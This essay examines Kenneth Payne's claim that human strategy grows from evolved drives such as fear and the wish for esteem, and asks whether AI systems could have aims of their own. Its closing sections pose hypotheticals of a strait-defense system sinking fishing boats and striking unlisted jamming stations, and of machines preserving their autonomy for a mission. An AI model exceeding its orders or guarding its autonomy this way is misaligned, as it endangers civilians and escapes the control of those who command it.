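# Evolved motivation and emotion as the source of strategy, and whether machines can have aims of their own

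## Strategy, motives and machines: the background

Strategy is the use of force, or the threat of it, for a political purpose against an opponent who also chooses. Until recently only humans practiced it, and theories of strategy have largely been about what people fear, want and expect of each other. Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, argues that it grew out of motives that natural selection built into our species. Computer systems now do some of the planning, but natural selection did not shape them. A planning system can work out how to hold a strait, including where to sweep for mines, which coastal batteries to hit first and how many escorts a convoy needs. The question is what could make the system want to hold the strait.

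The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, describes how the Maven Smart System, a military command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software, helped their forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within about a month. The US Navy also sought ways to counter Iranian mines from the AI firm Domino, whose main selling point was speed (Stone, 2026, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines*). Nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries deploy such targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems do not assess whether more strikes bring strategic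 success. People supplied the purpose of the war and had to judge whether the strikes served it. The dispute is over whether this reliance on people is a limit of present software or of machines in general.

### What moves people to war

In a talk at Oxford, Payne defined military strategy as "the use of organised social violence in pursuit of some political goal". The definition should also cover threats, since a navy can close a strait by announcing mines that it never lays. It should include the opponent's freedom to choose as well, because an opponent, unlike bad weather, can watch the minesweepers and lay new mines behind them. Against such an opponent, a strategist needs what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants and intends.

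The Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz argued in *On War*, published posthumously in 1832, that three tendencies are at work in every war. Passion, by which he meant hatred and enmity, acts like a blind natural force. Chance makes war a matter of probabilities and leaves room for a commander's creativity. Policy makes war an instrument of a political purpose, and to that extent subjects it to reason. He associated passion mainly with the people, chance with the commander and the army, and policy with the government.

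It is not obvious where the aims come from in this scheme. An article on Clausewitz in Military Strategy Magazine attributes them to passion, as the source of a war's original motivation and an influence on its objectives. They could also come from policy, since governments set the political purpose. But a government that reasons about how to protect its oil exports already cares about them, and it is hard to see how reasoning alone could have made it care.

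Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the fifth century BC, gave a list of motives that scholars of strategy still use. In *The Outbreak of the Peloponnesian War (432 B.C.)*, a passage from his history, he has Athenian envoys defend their empire before an assembly at Sparta. The envoys say that the allies asked Athens to take command against Persia, and that circumstances then drove the city to expand, "fear being our principal motive, though honor and self-interest came in afterwards". They say that later, when some allies had revolted and Sparta was no longer friendly, Athens thought it unsafe to give up the empire because every ally that left would go over to Sparta. They add that anyone else would have done the same.

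"Honor" is the older word for the esteem of others when a person or group will fight to keep it. The envoys are pleading a case, so they are not neutral about their own motives, but their speech contains a distinction that matters for machines. Their fear is partly a feeling and partly a forecast that defecting allies would strengthen Sparta. The forecast was correct, and a planner with no feelings could have made it from a map and a list of ships. A concern for honor is harder to derive this way, except where a reputation helps to secure something else.

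### Why a trait evolved, and what moves the individual who has it

Biologists distinguish two kinds of explanation, and Payne's argument depends on both. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, credits the distinction to the biologist Ernst Mayr. A proximate, or immediate, explanation describes the mechanism in the individual and how it develops. An evolutionary explanation describes the trait's history and the advantage it gave. For example, the proximate explanation of fever includes the mechanisms that detect infection and raise body temperature, while the evolutionary explanation includes how the capacity for fever helped those who had it.

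Fear works the same way. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* (Al-Shawaf, Lewis and Acevedo, 2026) describes how fear fixes an individual's attention on possible threats, shifts energy from digestion to the skeletal muscles, and prompts defense or escape. The evolutionary explanation is that animals that reacted to danger this way escaped more often and left more descendants. Someone who runs from a dog because it frightens her doesn't need to know that explanation.

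*Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* describes Mayr's example of a warbler that left his porch in New Hampshire one August night and flew south. In his account, the bird migrated because its ancestors had the same inherited behavior and reproduced successfully. This explanation doesn't require the bird to have reproduction, or anything else, as a goal.

This rules out some quick inferences about people and machines. Even if the wish for status evolved because it helped our ancestors reproduce, a general who seeks glory is not necessarily trying to have children. Similarly, a machine that natural selection did not produce might still contain something that functions as fear does in an animal. The machine's lack of evolutionary ancestry is a reason to doubt this, perhaps a strong one, but someone would still have to examine the mechanism.

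### Emotions, drives and aims

Psychologists do not agree on a definition of emotion. Al-Shawaf and colleagues treat emotions as mechanisms that coordinate attention, memory, bodily changes and behavior to solve a recurring problem. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) defines them by reward and punishment. A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will escape or avoid. Motivation is then the state in which an animal acts to get an expected reward or avoid a punisher, and emotion is the state that follows when the reward or punisher arrives or fails to arrive. Neither definition requires conscious feeling, so one can ask whether a machine has something that works like fear without first settling whether it feels anything.

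Some rewards, such as the taste of food to a hungry animal, need no learning. Rolls estimates that there may be about 100 unlearned rewards and punishers, each specified by different genes. Other things, such as the sight of food, become rewarding because the animal learns to connect them with unlearned rewards.

"Drive" once had a fairly narrow meaning. *The dark side of emotion* describes an early and influential theory, drive reduction, which traced motivation to the body's efforts to keep itself in balance, with hunger as the standard example. The debate about strategy involves a wider range of motives, so "evolved drive" here means any motive, such as fear or the wish for status, that natural selection built into a species. The distinction between drives and emotions is not clear-cut. *The neurobiology of emotion–cognition interactions* observes that hunger changes motivation but is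 not conventionally considered an emotion, whereas Al-Shawaf and colleagues include it in their list of emotions because it coordinates mind and body as fear does.

An aim is final if an agent pursues it for its own sake, and instrumental if the agent pursues it to reach another aim. For example, a state clears mines so that tankers can pass. It wants them to pass because oil brings in money, and it wants the money for other things. The chain has to end at something that somebody cares about directly. Software can clearly add instrumental aims to such a chain, but it is unclear whether it can have a final aim of its own.

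Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, make a similar distinction for living things. They call self-persistence, surviving long enough to replicate, the terminal goal of a biological agent, and they class activities that serve it, such as regulating temperature, as instrumental goals. By Mayr's standard, this mixes the two kinds of explanation. Replication explains why a bacterium has its machinery, but the bacterium need not aim to replicate, just as a hungry person may want only dinner.

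### How a learning system gets its reward function

A reinforcement learner is a program that learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of its situation, picks an action, and then receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. Over many rounds, training adjusts the program so that actions that led to more total reward become more likely.

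Suppose engineers train a program in a simulated strait, giving it one point for every tanker that gets through and taking away fifty for every ship lost. The program may find convoy patterns that no admiral has tried. If the engineers reverse the signs of the scores, the same program will use the same learning method to learn to close the strait.

So the preference for an open strait came from the engineers. Hamidi and Deacon make the general point that in AI research the engineer provides the reward function, while in animals motivation comes from evolution. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the animal case as two loops. In the inner loop, an individual learns during its lifetime to get more of what its inborn reward function favors. In the outer loop, mutation and natural selection set the reward functions of the next generation, over time favoring those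 that lead animals to have more offspring.

Engineers can also imitate the outer loop by searching many candidate reward functions for the one whose learners do best on a measure of fitness. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, covers experiments of this kind in a simulated task built around hunger and thirst. The best reward function reflected both regular features of the environments and how the agent interacted with them. The experimenters chose the measure of fitness but did not write that reward function by hand.

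The finished system may also pursue something other than its reward function. Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that modern AI "faithfully seeks to maximise its exogenous reward function", where "exogenous" means coming from outside. Training guarantees only that the system's behavior scored well in training, so Payne's phrase is a natural shorthand. The system might pursue the score, safe passage for tankers, or something else that coincided with both in the simulator. Selection similarly favored reproduction in warblers and produced a bird that flies south.

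Payne also expected more doubt about the right reward function for strategic decisions than for tactical ones, which concern how to win a particular engagement. An engineer can count tankers, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a war was worth fighting.

### How developers make a language model

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, starts from text. Developers feed it enormous quantities of writing and train it to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) states the objective formally. For a text that runs x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, training adjusts the model to make this sum as large as possible:

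log P(x₁ | x₀) + log P(x₂ | x₀, x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₀, x₁, x₂) + …

Each P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, given everything before it. Nothing in the formula rewards winning, surviving or gaining anyone's respect. But people who wanted those things wrote much of the text, and a model that is good at predicting the next line of a threatened king's letter must have learned something about how threatened kings behave.

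Further training turns this predictor into an assistant. Verma (2026), in the practical handbook *What Broke & Why*, divides this training into three parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, which teaches it form. Preference tuning then teaches what Verma calls taste. In its best-known version, people pick the answer they prefer from each pair, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

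In the remaining part, a program judges the model's output. It might run a test on a piece of code, or compare a solution with a reference answer, as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes. The model produces an output o for a question whose correct answer is a, the program returns a reward r(o, a), and training raises the average reward over many questions.

People therefore shape a language model at every stage, by writing text, rating answers and writing the checking programs. How much room this leaves for aims of its own depends on what "its own" means. Payne distinguishes agents whose motivation is directed, meaning that others fully set their aims, from agents whose motivation is autonomous, meaning that they develop and follow aims themselves. But the motives he has in mind for the autonomous agent are "subordinate" ones, which it forms while trying to do what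 people asked. These are instrumental aims, and acquiring a new final aim would be a larger step.

### Three claims that can come apart

Payne's argument contains three claims, and one can be true even if another is false.

Payne claims that human strategy comes from evolved drives, and describes strategy before AI as the work of "evolved, embodied and encultured human minds". A rival explanation is that strategy comes from the situation, because two parties able to destroy each other have reason to arm, threaten and bargain, whether they are human or machine. If that explanation were enough, a machine could arrive at much of human strategy without any human motives.

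Payne also makes the separate claim that machines lack those drives. In a 2016 essay for the blog Defence in Depth, he argued that a machine faces no inevitable death and has no reproductive stake in its social status, so it would feel no need to guard its prestige. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to hesitate before accepting this. It proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters while predicting text, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same idea from the AI company where the three work, describes human-like behavior as the apparent default. If simulated characters bring human motives with them, Payne could be wrong about these machines even if he is right about people.

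The boldest claim is that a machine without evolved drives cannot originate an aim, meaning that it cannot come to pursue something nobody specified. Payne accepts this only with a qualification. In Defence in Depth he called a machine without consciousness an "unreflective executor" of the goals people gave it, but he allowed that a machine left to find its own solutions would need to preserve its autonomy to carry out its mission. Hamidi and Deacon come closer to the bold claim. They argue that any theory of agency has to rest on the thermodynamics of how life began, but they stop short of saying that nothing artificial could meet that standard. The experiments in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* are a possible counterexample, because their reward functions emerged from a search. They count as one only if choosing the measure of fitness does not already amount to specifying the aim.

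## Payne's case that human strategy is evolved psychology

Payne makes his case about human strategy in two books. In *The Psychology of Strategy*, he studied how the Johnson and Nixon administrations made decisions during the Vietnam War. In *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018), he discussed chimpanzees and early humans, and argued that the need to think about war shaped the human mind. A reader can accept one half of the case without the other, since pride and anger may well have motivated American presidents even if war had nothing to do with how people came to have those feelings.

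### From chimpanzee raids to large groups

Payne starts with chimpanzees because they are among our closest relatives and they kill their neighbors. In his Oxford talk, he described how they patrol a neighboring group's territory and attack when they heavily outnumber whoever they find, typically by about ten to one. Otherwise, they retreat in silence. In a war at Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, one group wiped out another over several years, except for a few females who joined the winners. Following the primatologist Richard Wrangham, Payne argues that these attacks are possible because chimpanzees have to spread out to find food, which lets a raiding party catch a neighbor alone.

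He is less sure that this counts as strategy. He thinks chimpanzees have some ability to read intentions, but that much of their raiding is probably instinctive. To show the difference, he describes an experiment in which two players sat back to back and each chose a shape. One won if the shapes matched, the other if they differed. Chimpanzees came very close to the mathematically best way of playing, and they adjusted quickly when the payoffs changed. People did worse. Payne thinks they were trying to guess what their opponent had in mind, while the chimpanzees just wanted the reward. If he is right, theory of mind was a handicap in that game, and his account depends on it having helped in other situations.

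Payne traces the origins of human strategy to life in large groups. Among primates, species with a larger neocortex (the outer part of the brain) tend to live in larger groups. Extending that relationship to humans gives a group of about 150, known as Dunbar's number after the anthropologist Robin Dunbar. A bigger brain helps its owner keep track of others' changing status and sexual relationships. But the correlation doesn't explain why people would want to live in such large groups, where they have to compete for food. Tanner Greer, who writes about East Asian strategic thought, quotes Payne's answer in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Psychology of Strategy & Strategy, Evolution, and War*: "the threat of war". A large group could defeat a small one or scare it off.

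The rest of Payne's argument starts from life among people who are not close kin. Someone in such a group has to judge who will return a favor and who will run away in a raid, and he does better if others judge him well. Life in a large group therefore favors both theory of mind and a concern for esteem. Theory of mind also makes deception easier, since it is hard to surprise an enemy without some idea of what he expects. Payne dates the full development of these abilities to about 100,000 years ago, according to *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, a review by US Air Force captain Brian Hill from Air University Press. Payne counts this development as one of only two real revolutions in strategy, along with artificial intelligence.

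### Why numbers pay more than proportionally

The step in Payne's argument from war to large groups depends on how much an extra fighter is worth. Payne relies here on a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. *Fight the power* (Johnson and MacKay 2015), by a political scientist and a mathematician, applies the same model to human evolution.

Suppose a blue side has m fighters and a red side has n. All are equally skilled, and anyone can attack anyone. Each side then loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of its enemies:

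dm/dt = −αn  and  dn/dt = −αm

Here α is the rate at which one fighter puts enemies out of action. Dividing the left equation by the right one gives dm/dn = n/m, which rearranges to m dm = n dn. Integrating from the starting numbers m₀ and n₀ gives

m₀² − m² = n₀² − n²

A side's strength is therefore proportional to the square of its numbers, which is why Lanchester's result is called the square law. If 100 blues fight 100 reds all at once, the two sides destroy each other. Suppose instead that the blues fight the reds in two groups of 50, one after the other. After the first fight, √(100² − 50²) ≈ 87 blues remain. After the second, √(7,500 − 2,500) ≈ 71 remain, so the blues have destroyed an equal force and lost only about 29.

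This works because several fighters can gang up on one. Where the ground forces people into duels, as in a narrow mountain pass, Lanchester's linear law applies instead, and splitting the reds gains the blues nothing. Johnson and MacKay calculate the risk to an individual fighter whose side outnumbers an equally skilled enemy by three to one and fights to the finish. His chance of dying is 1 in 3 in a series of duels, but 1 − √(1 − 1/9), or about 1 in 18, under the square law. At the ten-to-one odds that Payne gives for chimpanzees, the square-law formula gives about 1 in 200.

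There is some evidence that animals behave as though they knew this. *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle*, by Wilson, Britton and Franks, found that a square-law model predicted how willing chimpanzees were to enter a contest when researchers played them the calls of strangers. Johnson and MacKay concede that the evidence from human battles is poor, and recorded battles more often seem to follow a linear law. They think the square law suits raids better, because an isolated victim has nobody to stand back to back with. One of their examples comes from the English explorer Samuel Hearne, who in 1771 traveled with a party of Dene in northern Canada. The Dene found an Inuit camp, judged that they outnumbered the people in its five tents, waited until about one in the morning and killed everyone without losing a man.

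But the arithmetic supports raiding more directly than it supports large groups. In the worked example, the blue side was no bigger than the red side but was better at catching its enemy divided, which chimpanzees manage with brains about a third the size of ours. Payne can reply that both sides can raid, so the larger community still has the advantage in the long run. That seems plausible to me only if the larger community can also feed itself and hold together.

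### The free-rider problem

The hard part of fighting as a group is holding it together, because someone who hangs back from a raid shares in the captured territory without taking even a 1 in 18 risk. Greer notes that ants fight battles with more than 30 million casualties, but the ants in a colony are often the daughters of a single queen, whereas humans die for people who share very few of their genes.

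Payne answers that war solved the problem of shirking. Groups full of shirkers lost, so the survivors came from groups whose members cooperated and monitored each other. He finds traces of this in how people play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. People tend to cooperate even when they play only once, with a stranger, and so do actual prisoners, more than the theory predicts.

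The experiments are consistent with Payne's answer but give little reason to prefer it, because people may bring to the laboratory habits that serve them well in ordinary life, where they usually meet again. His answer also requires wars to have been so frequent and deadly that the losses of uncooperative groups outweighed the advantage shirkers had within every group.

*Intergroup aggression in chimpanzees and war in nomadic hunter-gatherers* (2012) evaluates a cultural alternative, the idea that people are by nature as cautious in a fight as chimpanzees and that self-sacrifice comes from cultural systems of reward, punishment and coercion. A soldier might hold the line because his army shoots deserters and his village honors the brave. He would still be motivated by esteem, but which acts earn it would depend on his culture.

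### How old is war?

Payne's argument depends on war having been common while the human mind was evolving. In the talk, he cited figures that the Oxford researcher Max Roser had collected. One community of hunter-gatherers in California in the 1840s had 1,450 violent deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 0.33 battle deaths per 100,000 for the whole world in 2007. But a single community in the decade of the Gold Rush is weak evidence of how common war was in Africa 100,000 years ago. Johnson and MacKay cite a broader estimate, from archaeological and ethnographic studies, that war caused around 15% of male deaths.

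Payne most needs archaeological evidence from the Pleistocene, the long period in which humans evolved. Greer points out that evidence of war is plentiful for the Mesolithic, which followed the last ice age, but much scarcer for the Pleistocene. Payne is therefore arguing from later societies and from apes. The scarcity doesn't show that people lived in peace, because small raids leave few traces and few skeletons survive from so long ago.

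Not all later societies have war either. The anthropologist Douglas Fry listed 70 that have no violent conflict between groups. Other surveys that Greer cites found that 10 to 15% of foraging societies had no experience of war when anthropologists first reached them, which implies that the great majority had some.

The evidence from chimpanzees is also disputed. According to Quillette's *The Political Chimp* (2018), a critic named Horgan objects that researchers had directly observed only 15 killings by groups of chimpanzees, about one every 28 years in a typical community, and had inferred or suspected many of the others. But Glowacki (2024), in *The controversial origins of war and peace*, explains that even a rare behavior can shape a species if those who take part leave more descendants than those who don't.

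Bonobos are a bigger difficulty. They are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, and nobody has reported one bonobo group killing members of another. Bonobos from different groups sometimes share food and groom each other. At one site 35% of encounters between groups involved physical aggression, but bonobos don't raid. Chimpanzees and bonobos became this different within about two million years, whereas the ancestor they share with us lived six to nine million years ago. Glowacki concludes that neither species is a reliable guide to that ancestor. He still thinks the evidence strongly suggests that small-scale war is older than farming, and that cooperation between groups is also part of our evolutionary history.

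That conclusion partly supports Payne. However, Glowacki counts any killing of outsiders by a coalition as war, whatever the motive, so his definition covers some ants. War in that sense could be very old, while strategy, which needs a political purpose, could be much younger. War could also have been one of several pressures that led people to live in large groups, without being the main one.

### What the evolved mind does to strategy

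Payne's account of present-day strategists draws mainly on laboratory psychology. People overestimate their chances in risky ventures and their control over events. They also tend to attribute other people's behavior to character when circumstances would explain it better. For example, a government may blame its enemy's mine-laying on fanaticism and overlook its own air strikes as the cause.

The political scientists Dominic Johnson, who wrote on Lanchester with MacKay, and James Fowler modeled how natural selection could favor overconfidence, even though it is a mistake. In their model, rivals decide whether to claim a resource by comparing their own strength with their opponent's. An individual who overrates himself gets into fights he will lose, but he also gains resources that someone who judged his own strength more accurately would have left alone. If the resource is valuable enough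 compared with the harm from fighting, the overconfident do better on average. A trait that helped in quarrels over a water hole could therefore be ruinous between states with nuclear weapons.

These biases may not be universal. Greer cites work by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others suggesting that optimism bias appears differently in East Asian and Western populations. Henrich complains more generally that psychologists have done too few comparative experiments to tell innate processes from the products of centuries of culture. Greer asks whether Payne has described the psychology of strategy or only the psychology of Western strategy. A bias could be innate and still vary with upbringing, but Payne can't establish that from Western subjects alone.

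Emotions change judgment as well as motivation. Greer reports strong evidence that anger makes people more certain of their beliefs and decisions, so an angry president and a sorrowful one may interpret the same intelligence report differently. Greer also remarks that people take an insult to their country personally, especially when it is under attack, though nobody gets angry when a stranger disparages the local weather. Payne uses this to argue against the view that states fight for interests and that honor is incidental. "There is no interest without identity," he writes, since people have to care about a group before its interests can move them.

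#### Loss aversion and the strength of defense

In *On the psychology of defence*, Payne (2016) uses loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, to explain Clausewitz's claim that defense is stronger than attack. He relies on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. If people can have $50 for certain or toss a coin for $100 or nothing, most take the $50. If they must instead lose $50 for certain or toss a coin between losing $100 and losing nothing, most toss the coin, although the odds and amounts are the same. Payne infers that a defender will gamble to keep what he has, while an attacker becomes cautious once he has taken some of what he wanted.

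The coin tosses show that people take risks to avoid losses, a tendency Kahneman and Tversky distinguished from loss aversion. Payne treats the two as the same, but his evolutionary explanation fits loss aversion better. For people living close to starvation, losing a week's food does much more harm than gaining a week's food does good, so it makes sense to weigh losses heavily. By the same reasoning, gambling to avoid a certain loss makes sense only if that loss would be disastrous.

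Payne admits that attackers have often won, that terrain, technology and numbers are hard to control for, and that it can be hard even to tell who is attacking. Some of the difference between attackers and defenders also has nothing to do with feelings, and a planner indifferent to loss would still face it. Clausewitz thought that terrain and the passage of time helped the defender. De Dreu and Gross model attack and defense as games in which the attacker gains by mismatching the target's level of defense, and the defender gains by matching the attacker's competitiveness.

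### Vietnam and the 70% memo

Payne chose Vietnam partly because the records are so good, including recordings of presidents at work. *Strategy is psychology* describes how officials under Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, treated the war as a kind of bargaining. The United States would bomb North Vietnam, wait for it to back down, and bomb harder if it didn't. North Vietnam didn't back down, and each failure tempted Washington to escalate, as prospect theory would predict of people who think they are losing. Payne also sees injured pride in President Johnson, who was bothered by the "pissant" Vietnamese, and in Henry Kissinger, who thought them "insolent".

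Some of the mistakes in Vietnam can be explained without evolved psychology. In *Book Review*, Warren recounts an example from Payne's book. General William Westmoreland concluded from masses of data that the United States would win if it killed enemy soldiers faster than they could be replaced, but he left Vietnamese resolve out of the calculation. A computer that had the same data and also left out resolve could have made the same error.

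The best-known piece of evidence is a memo that John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, drafted for McNamara on March 24, 1965. In *Proposed Course of Action re: Vietnam* (1965), which Hostos Community College has put online, McNaughton gave percentages to the aims of the United States:

| US aim in South Vietnam | Weight |
|---|---|
| Avoid a humiliating defeat "to our reputation as a guarantor" | 70% |
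| Keep South Vietnam, and then neighboring territory, from China | 20% |
| Let the South Vietnamese enjoy a better and freer life | 10% |

He added that the aim was not to "help a friend". Greer presents the memo as part of Payne's evidence that officials fought for esteem, and the word "humiliating" supports that reading. According to Famous Trials, a website about notable court cases, the same word or an equivalent appears in many memos from the spring and summer of 1965.

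But McNaughton wrote about reputation as a guarantor, and his reasons were quite calculating. He worried that other countries would draw conclusions about American "power, resolve and competence" in later crises. He considered each audience, including allies who needed to be able to trust the United States as an underwriter. He also proposed that, in case of failure, officials publicize everything unusual about South Vietnam, presumably so that nobody would generalize from a defeat there. On this reading, reputation was an instrumental aim that someone without pride could also have.

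The two readings are hard to separate, because a leader who craves respect and a leader who needs credible alliances will often do the same things. It would help to find cases where officials accepted heavy losses to avoid a humiliation that no ally or enemy would have learned about. The percentages are one official's guesses in a first draft, so they can't show how much esteem mattered to the administration as a whole.

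Warren asks why Nixon felt so invested in the war if it was so personal for Johnson. Nixon may have identified with the nation's standing just as Johnson did. Or both men may have been responding to their situation, with allies watching and tens of thousands of Americans already dead by the time Nixon took office.

### Counting wars by motive

Richard Ned Lebow, a scholar of international relations, has tried to measure the importance of esteem in war. *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security or material interests* (Lebow, 2013) summarizes a data set of 94 wars between states since 1648, all involving great powers or rising powers that hoped to join them. Lebow identified who started each war and why. Standing, his term for a state's rank in the eyes of others, was a primary or secondary motive in 62 wars, about two thirds. Security was a motive in 19, revenge in 11 and material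 interest in 8. These add up to more than 94 because a war can have several motives.

States have no emotions, as Lebow says, but the people who run them do, and so do the citizens who feel better about themselves when their country wins. This is very close to Payne's point about identification. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow also argues that leaders who seek honor, especially angry ones, dismiss risks and ignore people who warn them.

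Lebow's count has weaknesses. He included only wars with more than 1,000 deaths, and a reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly questions his view that he needed no tests of statistical significance. Assigning a motive to a king who died three centuries ago also takes a lot of judgment. Lebow counted only the motives of those who started the wars. He says that security was a primary concern of every state that came under attack, so fear would look much more important in a count that included both sides.

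Lebow notes that standing also confers influence, so it can be a means to other ends, which raises the same difficulty as McNaughton's memo. Azar Gat, a historian of war, makes a related argument about evolution, tracing fighting among foragers to competition over resources and mates. He treats the pursuit of status and revenge as largely derived from that competition. This needn't contradict Lebow, because a king can want status for its own sake, whatever caused that desire to evolve.

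The political scientist Stephen Rosen looks for mechanisms inside the individual leader. He argues that people often choose a course of action early by matching a crisis to an emotionally charged memory, and that testosterone affects how some men respond to challenges to their status. His approach could in principle explain why leaders in the same position behave differently, which an account of traits shared by the whole species cannot do.

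Changes in the frequency of war are hard to explain by evolved drives alone. According to Lebow, the great powers were at war 95% of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, 71% in the eighteenth, and 29% between 1815 and 1914. Human nature can't have changed that fast. Lebow credits new ideas, including the discovery that trade can make all sides richer and the growth of peaceful ways to win standing. In 2013 he expected wars involving great or rising powers to become much rarer. The American war with Iran counts against that forecast, though one war can't refute it. If Lebow is right about the past, people inherit a wish for esteem and learn from their culture whether war is a way to get it.

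### What remains if war did not shape the mind

Greer complains that Payne offers no testable hypotheses or models. For instance, Payne suggests that wars over honor tend to become ritualized, with more display and closer attention to rules. Greer asks why, in that case, Greek norms of honor shaped the first ten years of the war between Athens and Sparta but had so little force later. A model would have to predict when fear or interest takes over from honor.

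In a passage that Greer quotes, Payne regrets how hard it is to show reliably how psychology affects strategy. Shaffer (2019), in *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, also reports that Payne admits his argument is speculative. Greer adds, in The Scholar's Stage's *Psychology Makes the Strategist*, that the books may be more useful for the research they could start than for what they prove.

Much of Payne's case doesn't require war to have driven the evolution of human psychology. Dunbar's explanation of large brains also works if people gathered in large groups for another reason, such as protection from predators. They would still have had to keep track of allies and rivals, and theory of mind would still have been useful. A concern for esteem would have helped anyone who depended on others to share food. Payne's explanation of loss aversion rests on scarcity, which foragers faced with or without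 enemies. Once people had these traits, they could use them in war. In *The evolutionary anthropology of war*, Glowacki, Wilson and Wrangham take a position between this view and Payne's. They argue that war is an evolved strategy for coalitions of males, but that it emerges from several psychological mechanisms, such as hostility to outsiders, rather than from a single instinct.

The evidence from Vietnam and from Lebow's wars would still stand, since it concerns what motivated leaders, not how they acquired those motives. But Payne could no longer claim that the human mind is adapted to strategy in particular. That would make it harder for him to treat fear and the wish for esteem as part of strategy itself, because they might only be motives that humans happened to bring to it.

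## Payne on what a machine without evolved drives would want

Payne began writing about what machines might want in 2016, shortly after DeepMind's AI program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go. He argues that fear and the wish for esteem are part of strategy, so a machine that lacks both should be a strange strategist. He has kept to that view, but has treated machines with their own aims as a remote possibility.

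### Creativity and motivation as separate questions

In *Strategy, creativity and artificial intelligence*, the first of his two posts that year for the blog Defence in Depth, Payne described creativity as a powerful way of realizing our goals. On this view, creativity is useful only to someone who already wants something. He left the subject of motivation for the second post. His answer to whether machines would make good strategists was "yes, but not yet, or any time soon".

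Payne denied that AlphaGo had been creative. The program learned by playing itself many times, and it combined this learning with a method for narrowing the possible moves to the promising ones. Some of its moves surprised onlookers, who credited it with intuition. Payne thought they were reading a human thought process into a calculation. He believed real creativity requires a conscious mind that can reflect on what an idea means in its context. He allowed that a future machine might need only a "souped-up version" of AlphaGo's calculation, but he thought the real world too ambiguous for the methods of 2016.

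In the second post on Defence in Depth, Payne considered two ways of building a machine with general intelligence. Engineers could copy the functions of the human mind one at a time, with one module for emotion and another for remembering events. He compared the result to Frankenstein's monster, because human emotions are answers to human problems. Engineers could instead let a machine find its own ways of coping with its surroundings, so that its motives grew out of the problems it met. Payne thought this more promising, though he doubted that the motives would look human. He argued that emotions help a mind with narrow attention decide what comes first, and that a machine running many processes in parallel might not need them.

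But a machine that processes information in parallel still needs priorities. An air-defense system that can track ten incoming missiles but has only six interceptors has to choose which missiles to stop, so it needs some way to rank them. It could do this by calculation, so Payne may still be right that it needs no emotions.

Payne assumes that a machine's reproduction wouldn't depend on its standing, and so argues that it would not guard its prestige or favor its kin. A machine could still get such motives some other way, and his assumption is weaker for today's language models than for the machine he had in mind. Developers adjust these models toward answers that people rate highly, and they have little reason to keep a model that nobody likes. A model's future therefore depends on what people think of it, though this may not produce anything like a wish for esteem.

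Payne's argument also does not rule out instrumental aims, such as a machine's need to preserve its autonomy for the sake of a mission. By the same reasoning, a machine that bargains for a government would need other governments to believe its threats. It would then protect its reputation for much the same reasons McNaughton gave in 1965, even though it felt no pride.

Payne expected a conscious machine to ask why it was pursuing its goals at all, and he saw nothing that rules out consciousness in machines. In the first post, he counted himself among the functionalists, who hold that a mind depends on how a system is organized, not on what it is made of. Near the end of the second, he imagined artificial agents that pursue ends for us at first and "maybe one day on their own".

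Payne argues that a machine won't inherit our aims, and that without consciousness it will carry out the goals people give it without reflecting on them. This is a much weaker claim than that machines cannot have aims. Questioning a goal may not require consciousness, since a program can check one goal against another and report a conflict. If it doesn't, machines are closer to having aims of their own than Payne thought.

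### Directed and autonomous motivation

Payne returned to motivation in a 2018 article for the journal Survival, where he distinguished directed agents from autonomous ones. The difference is one of degree, and he tied it to the principal–agent problem in social science, in which someone who delegates a task (the principal) can't be sure that whoever carries it out (the agent) will do what she wanted.

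Suppose a navy orders a system to keep a strait open. The system sinks every small boat that comes near a tanker, including fishing boats, because nobody told it not to. Its motivation is directed throughout, and the fault lies in the navy's instructions. Now suppose the system determines that it can't protect tankers while the enemy is jamming its radio link, so it starts attacking jamming stations that were not on its target list. In Payne's terms, it has developed a subordinate motivation. It attacks the stations only to protect the tankers, but the attacks may widen the war beyond what the navy ordered.

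Payne placed the AI of 2018 at the directed end because it maximized a reward function that people had set. He saw no imminent prospect of a malign machine like HAL, the computer in the film *2001*. In his book of the same year, he wrote that the main effects would come from "AI acting in our interests", a line that Greer quotes in The Strategy Bridge. Such AI can still do harm, since the system that sank the fishing boats was also acting in the navy's interests as its instructions defined them.

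Human subordinates surprise their commanders too, but a commander can imagine being in their place. In a 2021 podcast interview for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, Payne said AI puts the principal–agent problem "on steroids" because the machine thinks so differently from people.

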